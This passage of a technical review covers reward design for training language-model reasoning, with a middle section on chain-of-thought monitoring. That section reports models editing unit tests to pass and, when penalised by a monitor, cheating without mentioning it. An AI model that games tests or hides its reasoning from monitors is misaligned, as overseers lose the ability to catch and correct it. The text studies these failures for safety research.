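| Separate credit for each step, only when all samples fail (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to failed groups mattered more than how they were combined. The gain over the answer checker was modest. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, averaged 26.6%, and VeriGate beat GRPO by 1.6 points with the 7-billion-parameter policy. Step scores helped most on problems where every sample had failed, because the checker could not distinguish between the samples. When training used only 2,969 such MATH problems, the policy reached 49.4% on GSM8K with the checker, 64.5% with the product of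 step scores and 68.0% with VeriGate.

VeriGate's normalisation cancels any change that shifts or rescales all the summed scores in a group equally, but it doesn't cancel padding, which changes only the padded sample's sums. If one sample has four steps and another has eight, and every step scores 0.9, the average summed score is 2.25 in the short sample and 4.05 in the long one. Training would therefore make the long sample's steps more likely and the short one's less likely. The DeepSeekMath variant of GRPO avoids this problem by normalising the step scores before adding them, though restatements that score above average would still be rewarded.

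Most published work still uses step rewards as a supplement. Gupta and Joshi wrote in October 2026 that most open reasoning models rely on checks of final answers and programs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several systems that combine the two kinds of reward. For example, Reward-SQL adds step scores to a right-or-wrong reward for database queries, and Posterior-GRPO makes the reward for reasoning depend on whether the code runs correctly. The 2026 experiments described above trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and chess, so they don't show how step rewards behave in the largest training runs.

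## What rewards do to the written reasoning

Even an accurate chain of thought may have little to do with the answer that follows it. In the chess experiments by Kim and colleagues, rewarding the written claims made them much more accurate but hardly changed how often the model chose the best move. This matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check a model's work or catch reward hacking. An outcome reward does not directly score the text, so the answer may stop depending on it. If the text itself is rewarded or penalised, the policy may change what it writes instead of what it does.

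### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) defines two measures of a model's written reasoning. Causal importance is how far the model's answer changes when the researchers cut its reasoning short. Sufficiency is whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. If a model settles on an answer and then writes a clear justification, its reasoning is sufficient but has no causal importance. Reasoning can also be causally important but insufficient, when the model depends on notes that skip too many steps for a reader to follow.

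To measure causal importance, the researchers stop the chain of thought after its first *k* tokens and make the model answer at once. Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the probability the model then gives to its eventual answer, and *p*<sub>T</sub> the same probability after all *T* tokens. The score is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

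JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are flips of two coins that land heads with probabilities *p*<sub>k</sub> and *p*<sub>T</sub>. If the model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, the two probabilities are always close and the score is near zero. If *p*<sub>k</sub> stays at 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, the score is about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms.

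The score also depends on how early the answer becomes clear. If the jump comes after the first tenth of the text and the rest is double-checking, the score is only about 0.05, even though the model needed that first tenth. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless.

Yu and colleagues measure sufficiency by deleting the answer from the reasoning and giving the rest to a second language model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. The sample scores 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Using GPT-4.1 mini instead gave very similar results. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass without containing every necessary step. It also compares the second model's two answers only with each other, so reasoning that clearly leads to a different answer from the original model's could pass too.

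### What an outcome reward did on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that programs can score. They chose tasks that the model could sometimes solve before this training.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Low initial scores rarely improved. The correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency, which suggests that an outcome reward mostly builds on the model's existing reasoning habits.

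On geometry problems, the trained model tended to write out slopes and line equations that led to the answer. When the task was to apply a series of operations to a matrix, its accuracy rose while its reasoning often shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. A Llama model of the same size ended up writing only the placeholder text from the prompt as its chain of thought on one logic puzzle.

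The researchers suspected that the model could learn many of these tasks without written reasoning. To test this, they repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that answered immediately finished about 5 percentage points ahead on average. Where at least one measure had ended high, the model that reasoned first was 18 points ahead. The low scores therefore mostly come from tasks where the written reasoning contributed nothing, which makes the declines less alarming than they first appear. Still, someone who reads the reasoning on such a task learns little about how the model got its answer.

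Causal importance and sufficiency improved more on harder learning problems. Both rose reliably on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points, but sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while sufficiency generally improved for a 7-billion-parameter model. All these models were small and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, far less than DeepSeek-R1-Zero could.

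### Two remedies

The first remedy was a little supervised training before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to explain solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the small model to imitate these explanations but not the final answers, then applied the usual outcome reward. The table shows approximate scores at the end of training.

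| Explanations imitated | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets, and even two examples helped. Both measures fell during reinforcement learning without examples but rose with them, so the effect of the same outcome reward on the reasoning depended on where the policy started. A likely reason is that the small model hardly ever produced a useful chain of thought for these tasks by itself, so the reward had none to reinforce.

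The second remedy needs no expert explanations. It adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

$$r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CIR},$$

where SR is the sufficiency score. To save computation, Yu and colleagues calculated causal importance at only ten points in each chain of thought. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other as well, and the final accuracy stayed close to that of the outcome reward alone. The best weights they tried were α = 1 and β = 1. With α = 1, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns as much as a right answer without it, so it is somewhat surprising that accuracy held up.

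A policy can exploit these rewards too. It could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, since the reader would then see the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter measure that also deletes restatements of the question, and the improvement remained. A policy could in principle raise causal importance by delaying whatever reveals the answer. However, concrete steps and explicit calculations became more common after training with either reward, as judged by a language model.

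There is less evidence for this remedy than for the first. The researchers ran three more random seeds for causal importance, with a slightly lower weight, but none for sufficiency because of the cost of calling the reader model. The added rewards contain no information about how to solve a task, and they did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks that the untrained model almost always failed.

### Why a penalty can teach concealment

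Both remedies encourage reasoning that leads to the answer. Developers can also search the text for signs of misbehaviour and penalise them. For example, a second language model, called a monitor, might read the policy's chain of thought and set the reward to zero whenever the text mentions cheating on a test.

The policy can avoid this penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and the reward is the same in both cases.

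| Kind of sample | Reward from tests alone | Reward from tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 1 | 1 |
| Cheating, discussed in the reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 10% of the samples are genuine solutions, 38% cheat openly, 2% cheat silently and the rest fail. With tests alone, only 20% of the rewarded samples are genuine. Adding the monitor raises this to 83%, so the penalty works well at first. But on a task that the policy almost never solves, genuine solutions might make up 0.5% of samples and silent cheating 2%. Silent cheating would then make up 80% of the rewarded samples and would tend to take over, as the most common kind of rewarded sample did in Rad and colleagues' analysis.

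GRPO gives every token in a sample the same advantage, so penalising a sample in which the model admits to cheating makes both the admission and the cheating less likely. But samples in which the model cheats without admitting it earn a reward, which makes cheating more likely again. If the monitor catches every admission, admissions appear only in penalised samples, so training always makes them less likely.

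### OpenAI's experiment

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They first showed that the reasoning was worth monitoring. During training on coding tasks, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time found two widely applicable ways to get around the unit tests. A monitor based on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these cases when it could read the chain of thought, but only 60% when it saw just the model's actions and outputs.

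They then trained a less advanced model on tasks where cheating was easy to detect. The model had to repair a small codebase so that its unit tests passed. It could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. If the tests passed, a program undid the model's changes to them and ran them again. It counted the sample as cheating if at least one test then failed. The monitor saw only the reasoning.

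When the reward depended only on the tests, the model cheated more as training went on. It did so openly, and halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. Baker and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sample also had to get past the monitor. The new model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first, but still cheated at a significant rate. The share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to near zero. In a typical example, the model reasoned about plausible repairs and which files to check, then altered a test so that it would pass.

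A monitor can also filter samples after training without contributing to the reward. Baker and colleagues compared a model trained against the monitor with one trained without it, drawing up to 32 samples from each until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor gave more genuine solutions and cheated no more often. From about a quarter of the way through, its accepted samples contained more and more cheating, while the rate for the other model stayed low. But by the middle of training, the other model, which cheated openly, often failed to produce an acceptable sample in 32 tries.

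A small amount of training against the monitor therefore improved results in both respects, but it is hard to know when to stop. In this experiment, a program could count the cheating independently of the monitor. Most tasks have no such count, so a developer would see only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms.

The cheating in this experiment was very simple, and a monitor that also saw the model's actions would have caught much of it. More complicated cheating may be harder to do without reasoning about it in writing. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

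### Accidental penalties at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google found the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

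If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, then hacks rose from 100 to 126 over the run. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it openly discussed fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who looked only at the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

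Other companies have mistakenly exposed the reasoning to graders while training models they released. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's case, in which some of the language models that scored samples could also see the chains of thought. This affected 1.5% of samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the scores the graders gave, and its own measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant.

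Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, but pointed out that the tests could miss a narrow effect. Suppose the policy mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 in every million samples, too few to show up in either test. The largest training runs may still include enough such samples to teach the policy to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated a probability of around 3% that training had suppressed this kind of evidence.

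Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' chain of thought to the reward more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This happened in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### Whether to shape the reasoning at all

The case for not rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself is that reinforcement learning already favours useful reasoning. In a post on evaluating how well chains of thought can be monitored, OpenAI describes training as a search for the reasoning that most helps the model earn a high reward. Because the model first learned to write from human text, useful reasoning is likely to be in ordinary language. If training never penalises what the reasoning contains, the model has no incentive to hide anything there.

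Reinforcement learning may make it harder for a model to disguise its reasoning. In a separate post, OpenAI measured how well models can control what they write in their chains of thought. One open 7-billion-parameter model's score fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. But models differ a lot in this ability, and Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more of it than any current model.

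Yu and colleagues' results limit this argument. If a model can do a task without written reasoning, an outcome reward gives it no incentive to write anything informative, even when there is nothing to hide. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's, because a chain of thought is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. But a shortcut may be much easier than the task it replaces, so a model may not need to write about the shortcut to take it.

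An outcome reward doesn't distinguish between two samples that give the same answer for very different reasons. The chain of thought is the one place where a developer might influence those reasons directly, so many researchers regarded step rewards and other feedback on the reasoning process as safer than outcome rewards. Baker and colleagues think their results complicate that view, since a penalty from a monitor is also feedback on the process. They suggest that developers might apply such feedback to only part of the chain of thought and leave the rest free for monitoring.

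An earlier form of this idea rewards legibility, which is how easily someone else can follow and check the reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained models to produce reasoning that is easier to verify, and their work inspired the sufficiency measure. Baker and colleagues also propose legibility and causal importance as possible training objectives. Such rewards don't directly punish a model for admitting that it cheated, so they give the policy less reason to hide cheating. But they don't guarantee honesty. For example, the sufficiency measure doesn't compare the reasoning with what the model did, so a clear description of a real fix could earn the reward even if the model then edited the tests. Yu and colleagues did not test their rewards on tasks that invite cheating.

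Supervised examples are a gentler way to shape the reasoning. They show the policy what useful reasoning looks like before reinforcement learning begins, and they don't reward a sample for getting past a monitor. The gains that Yu and colleagues got from just a few examples support this approach. The main risk is that the examples may not be candid. Baker and colleagues warn that supervised training could introduce reasoning that is harder to monitor and that reinforcement learning might later strengthen it. Redwood Research raises a related concern that models trained on the outputs of earlier models may inherit habits of concealment that developers would find very hard to trace.

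Training can also put pressure on the reasoning when no one grades it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give polite or harmless answers can change how it reasons. A penalty on length may lead the model to do more of its work without writing it down. Even fixing the training tasks in which a monitor has found cheating applies slight pressure, because cheating that the monitor misses still earns rewards. Baker and colleagues saw no evidence of this last effect in their own runs. They recommend that companies wanting to show users the reasoning have a separate model summarize it, so that the original text doesn't have to meet the standards for published answers.

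## Using the probability of a known answer as the reward

To measure causal importance, researchers track the probability a model assigns to its own final answer at each point in its reasoning. The probability it assigns to a known correct answer can serve as a reward. The policy generates its reasoning, the training system appends the reference answer stored with the task, and the reward depends on the probability the policy assigns to that answer. This likelihood reward needs no checker and works for any task with a stored answer, which could be a number, a proof or a paragraph of advice.

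### Reasoning as a hidden variable

A dataset usually contains a question *x* and an answer *a*\*, but not the reasoning *z* that connects them. Statisticians call such an unrecorded quantity a latent, or hidden, variable. A model's overall probability of giving the answer is a sum over all the chains of thought it might write:

$$p(a^*\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(a^*\mid x,z).$$

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, used this view to look for the reasoning that best accounts for a known answer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a chain of thought once both the question and the answer are known, which is called the posterior:

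$$p(z\mid x,a^*)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(a^*\mid x,z)}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid x)\,p(a^*\mid x,z')}.$$

The numerator is easy to compute for any one chain. The denominator sums over every possible chain, and a model that writes from left to right can't sample from the posterior directly. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a GFlowNet, which samples in proportion to its reward and so needs only the numerator.

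The posterior gives more weight to reasoning that is plausible as well as useful. Suppose a model writes chain A with probability 0.2 and then gives the right answer with probability 0.1. It writes chain B with probability 0.02 and then gives the right answer with probability 0.9. The posterior is proportional to the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.020 for A and 0.018 for B, so the two chains get almost equal weight. A method that only maximised the probability of the answer would choose B.

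This method beat supervised training by 10.9 percentage points at classifying text as subjective or objective, using a 6-billion-parameter model and ten labelled examples. Hu and colleagues also report a 63% improvement over supervised training and PPO on integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations. Most later work used the probability of the answer as an ordinary reward instead of sampling from the posterior.

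### The average verdict of a checker

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a method called VeriFree, which they derived from the usual right-or-wrong reward. Suppose only one string counts as correct. A checker gives 1 if the policy's answer *a* matches *a*\* and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the answers the policy might give after reasoning *z*, this reward is

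$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]\big]=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z).$$

The probability of the reference answer after a given chain of thought is the average reward the checker would give to answers sampled after it. Training with either reward pushes the policy in the same direction on average, but the probability is less noisy. If a chain of thought gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3, the checker returns 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, which is a standard deviation of 0.46, while the probability reward is 0.3 every time. The probability can also distinguish between samples when the checker would reject them all, for example if one chain of thought gives the reference answer a 4% chance and the others give it 1%.

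The calculation takes little enough compute to repeat for every sample, because the policy doesn't have to write an answer and a single pass through the network gives the probability of every token in the reference answer. However, a punctuation mark at the end of the reasoning can merge with the next character into a single token. Zhou and colleagues cut the reasoning one character early to avoid this, because training was unstable otherwise.

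They trained models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for a policy trained with a specialised language model as its checker. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 47.0%. The baseline also included penalties for format and answer length, so the differences may not come only from the choice of reward.

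### The two parts of the gradient

An ordinary reward is a fixed number as far as the policy gradient is concerned. A likelihood reward depends on the policy's own parameters, so differentiating it produces a second term. For a reward *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*), the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)R_\theta(z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)\big].$$

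The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, applied to the reasoning. The second term is supervised training on the reference answer, which makes that answer more probable after the reasoning but does not train the reasoning itself.

How strongly the second term acts depends on the choice of reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z).$$

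The supervised term has a weight equal to the answer's probability when that probability is the reward, and a weight of 1 when the log probability is the reward. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a constant weight encourages bad reasoning. In their example, the policy's reasoning ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. A log-probability reward still trains the policy at full weight to write 6 after that reasoning, which teaches it to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. A probability reward gives this update little weight because the policy assigns 6 a low probability. But if the reference answer is improbable after every chain of thought, a probability reward barely trains the policy.

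### Long reference answers

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks exponentially with length. The table shows how four rewards change with the length of the reference answer and the probability of each token.

| Reward | 3 tokens at 0.5 | 300 tokens at 0.5 | 300 tokens at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.125 | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷ |
| Average token probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
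| Log probability | −2.1 | −208 | −153 |
| Average log probability per token | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.51 |

Raising the probability of every token from 0.5 to 0.6 is a large improvement and increases the log probability by 55, but the probability reward stays so close to zero that the policy learns nothing from it. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, could in principle enlarge the tiny differences between probabilities. But if one sample's log probability is 5 higher than the rest, its probability is about 150 times larger, so the group's rewards would look like one success among failures.

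*RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and better reasoning raises the first to 0.05. The product becomes five times larger, while the average only rises from 0.537 to 0.550. Averaging therefore makes the reward less sensitive to a single unexpected word, such as a synonym the policy would not have chosen, but also less sensitive to a decisive error. If the probability of one crucial number in a 100-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the average drops by 0.009, while the log probability of the whole answer drops by 4.5.

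RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtracted score is the same for every sample on a task, so it mostly cancels when training compares samples within a group. The main effect probably comes from setting negative results to zero, which gives the same reward to all reasoning that does worse than no reasoning. RLPR skips tasks whose samples all get similar rewards. It treats the reward as a fixed number, so its gradient has no supervised term, and it reinforces the policy's reasoning together with the answer the policy wrote.

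Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 77,000 questions outside mathematics. It averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% with a rule-based checker, 52.0% for a separately trained model that used a language model as its checker, and 49.4% for VeriFree. Using the length-adjusted product of the token probabilities instead of their average lowered the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. Leaving out the subtraction or the filter lowered scores by less than three points.

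Human annotators labelled eight responses to each of 100 questions. On general questions, a rule-based matcher ranked a right response above a wrong one 61% of the time and a trained checker model 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Average token probability did better than both on these questions. On the mathematics questions, rule-based matching was already at 95%, which left little room for improvement. In a separate test on mathematics data, adding the likelihood reward to a rule-based one raised one benchmark by four points and lowered another by one.

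*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduced JEPO, which gives a reward to a whole group of chains of thought:

$$R(z_1,\dots,z_G)=\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z_i).$$

The ideal quantity is the log of the answer's average probability across all possible chains. The plain log-probability reward averages the logs instead, and by Jensen's inequality this average can never exceed the ideal. JEPO's estimate is also too low on average, but it gets closer as the group grows. If two chains give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average of the logs is −1.20, while JEPO's log of the average is −0.69. A failed chain therefore lowers the result less under JEPO, as long as another chain in the group succeeds. JEPO scores each chain by taking the group's value and subtracting the value the group would have without that chain.

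### A comparison on short and long answers

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared all these rewards under the same conditions. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 3 billion parameters, on four datasets. Two datasets had short answers that a program could check: MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. The other two had long reference answers and no checker. One was a set of about 50,000 proofs from NuminaMath, and the other was Alpaca, with about 50,000 responses to general requests.

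The baseline for each sample was the average reward of the other samples for the same question, without division by the standard deviation. Each question had 32 samples when answers were short and four when they were long. The table shows success rates on the short-answer problems, averaged over two random seeds. The first figure in each cell is for greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, and the second is for randomly sampled answers.

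| Model and problems | Right-or-wrong reward | Probability | Average token probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

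With greedy decoding, the likelihood rewards did about as well as the right-or-wrong reward, and usually slightly better. When the models sampled their answers, the log-probability reward did 7 to 13 points worse than the right-or-wrong reward. JEPO, which the researchers tested only with groups of four, was not clearly better than the plain log probability under greedy decoding.

The shape of the reward can explain this pattern. Suppose the reference answer is A on 60% of the questions of some type and B on the rest, and the policy can't tell which questions are which. If it answers A with probability *q*, its average probability reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = 1. Its average log-probability reward is 0.6 log *q* + 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = 0.6. Under greedy decoding, the policies that maximize these two rewards both always answer A and are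 right 60% of the time. When they sample their answers, the first is right 60% of the time and the second 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

In return, the log-probability reward produces models that are less often confidently wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to minus the average log probability per token of the reference answer. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty in the right answer. The Llama model's perplexity on MATH was 2.2 after training with the log probability, 7.1 with the probability and 13.9 with the right-or-wrong reward. Supervised training on the answers without reasoning gave 2.6. Reasoning therefore helped the log-probability model somewhat, at least on short answers.

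On long answers, it gained nothing. No checker could score the proofs or responses, so the researchers compared perplexities.

| Model and data | Perplexity before training | After probability reward | After log-probability reward | After supervised training | Reasoning tokens before and after log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
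| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

The probability reward did not improve the proofs, as expected from the length calculation. The log-probability reward only matched supervised training, and the policy almost stopped reasoning. The token counts include about five formatting tokens, so the Qwen model trained on proofs wrote almost no reasoning. Because the first term of the gradient acted on an almost empty chain of thought, training amounted to supervised learning. JEPO and average token probability gave nearly the same perplexities, and their chains of thought also shrank to between 9 and 34 tokens.

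Perplexity measures how well a model predicts one reference text. No one graded these models' own proofs, so the experiment doesn't show whether those proofs became more sound or less.

### Why the reasoning disappears

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, at the start of training, the models gave the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after a chain of thought. When they generated 1,000 chains for each of 100 questions, longer chains for the same question tended to give the reference answer a lower log probability. Because training compares samples on the same question, it favoured shorter chains from the beginning. On the mathematics problems, reasoning also became shorter at first under log-probability rewards, but its length later recovered.

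The researchers tried three remedies. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model and a penalty for writing fewer than a set number of tokens both kept the reasoning longer, but they made the reference answers less probable. The third remedy was a warm start, in which supervised training first taught the model to predict the reference answer after its own chains of thought. The reasoning then stabilised at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the final perplexity was no better than with supervised training alone.

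They suggest two explanations for why reasoning didn't help. First, useful long reasoning may take more training to develop, because it is hard to tell which of many tokens helped. This would fit the recovery on mathematics problems, but it doesn't explain why the probability reward caused no initial drop there. If it were the only cause, the length penalty should also have helped. Second, a model may be able to do some of its reasoning internally while it processes a long answer, but has little opportunity to do so with a short one.

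The scoring method may also contribute. The model predicts each token of a reference proof from all the tokens before it, and the first few lines often reveal the approach. Reasoning written before the proof then does little to raise the probability of the later tokens, even if the model would have needed that reasoning to write the proof alone.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues report, however, that JEPO eventually overtook supervised training on long answers in its original experiments, which used runs about ten times as long, larger batches and a lower learning rate. Reasoning may therefore disappear only in short runs. If so, likelihood rewards need far more computation for long answers than for short ones. No one has shown that the plain log-probability reward would also recover.

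Reasoning can also disappear under ordinary outcome rewards. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a policy chose labels that depend on judgement, and its reasoning shrank towards nothing after about 70 steps. Guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward. Enforcing longer reasoning helped a Mistral model but gave mixed results with a Qwen model. Whether reasoning disappears may therefore depend less on the likelihood reward than on whether written reasoning helps with the task.

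*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) finds that the answer's probability becomes worse at separating good reasoning from bad as chains of thought grow longer. The rewards for good and bad reasoning move closer together, and the variance of the rewards shrinks. Low variance slows training, so a method that works with short chains of thought may stall as the policy learns to write longer ones.

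### Valid answers in other words

All these rewards measure the probability of one stored text. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5, and after sound reasoning the policy writes 8/5 half the time and 1.6 the other half. A good checker would accept both and give an average reward of 1, but the probability reward is 0.5. The policy can raise it by learning the reference's notation without getting better at the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect on mathematics problems by adding equivalent answers to the training data, which improved results only slightly. The bias should be more serious for proofs and advice, where a good answer may differ from the reference in substance, not just notation.

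Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, looked for this bias in models trained with RLPR. They had a language model reword the reference answers and checked 2,000 of the results by hand, all of which were valid. They then compared how probable the original and reworded answers were at different stages of training. Their own method, DARL, gave the reworded answers more probability than RLPR did. Its reward is

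$$\bar r=\alpha\,r(a^*)+\beta\,\Delta\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta\le\frac{r(a^*)}{\gamma}\right],\qquad \Delta=\max\big(r(a^*)-r(a),\,0\big),$$

where *r* is the average token probability after the same reasoning, *a* is the policy's own answer, and α and β add up to one. The second part rewards an answer that is somewhat less probable than the reference. The bonus disappears if the gap is too large, and the permitted gap grows with the policy's confidence in the reference, at a rate set by γ.

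This formula does not test whether the different answer is valid. DARL assumes that if the policy assigns the reference a high probability, other answers it gives after the same reasoning are probably right too. This assumption is more plausible for a rewording than for a changed number, but a wrong answer can also fall within the permitted range.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DARL averaged 51.3% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 50.0% for RLPR. Nearly all of that gain came from a seven-point rise on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has only 30 problems. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DARL averaged 38.2% and RLPR 38.1%. DARL's advantage was larger on other tasks, about 12 points on logic and code and 3 on writing. A trained critic model graded the writing.

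### Credit for parts of the reasoning

The probability of a reference answer can also show which parts of the reasoning helped. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calculates the answer's average log probability after each step and credits the step with any increase. This takes much less compute than estimating a step's value from many continuations, because the model only has to score the reference answer once per step.

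*OPERA* (2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended questions. It rewards a step in which the policy reconsiders its work if the step contains one of a fixed set of reflective phrases and makes the reference response more probable. The reward doesn't depend on the size of the increase, so large random swings bring no extra reward, but a tiny chance increase still counts. Each further reflection receives a smaller reward, to discourage padding.

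*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) assigns credit to individual tokens. It first uses the log probability of the reference answer to set the advantage of the whole sample. It then compares each reasoning token's probability when the reference answer is added to the question with its probability under the starting model without the answer. Tokens that fit the known answer unusually well get a larger advantage, and the rest get a smaller one.

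| Training | Mathematics and science, seven benchmarks | General knowledge, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability reward | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| With unrestricted token credit | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| With limited token credit (GeneralThinker) | 34.0% | 37.0% |

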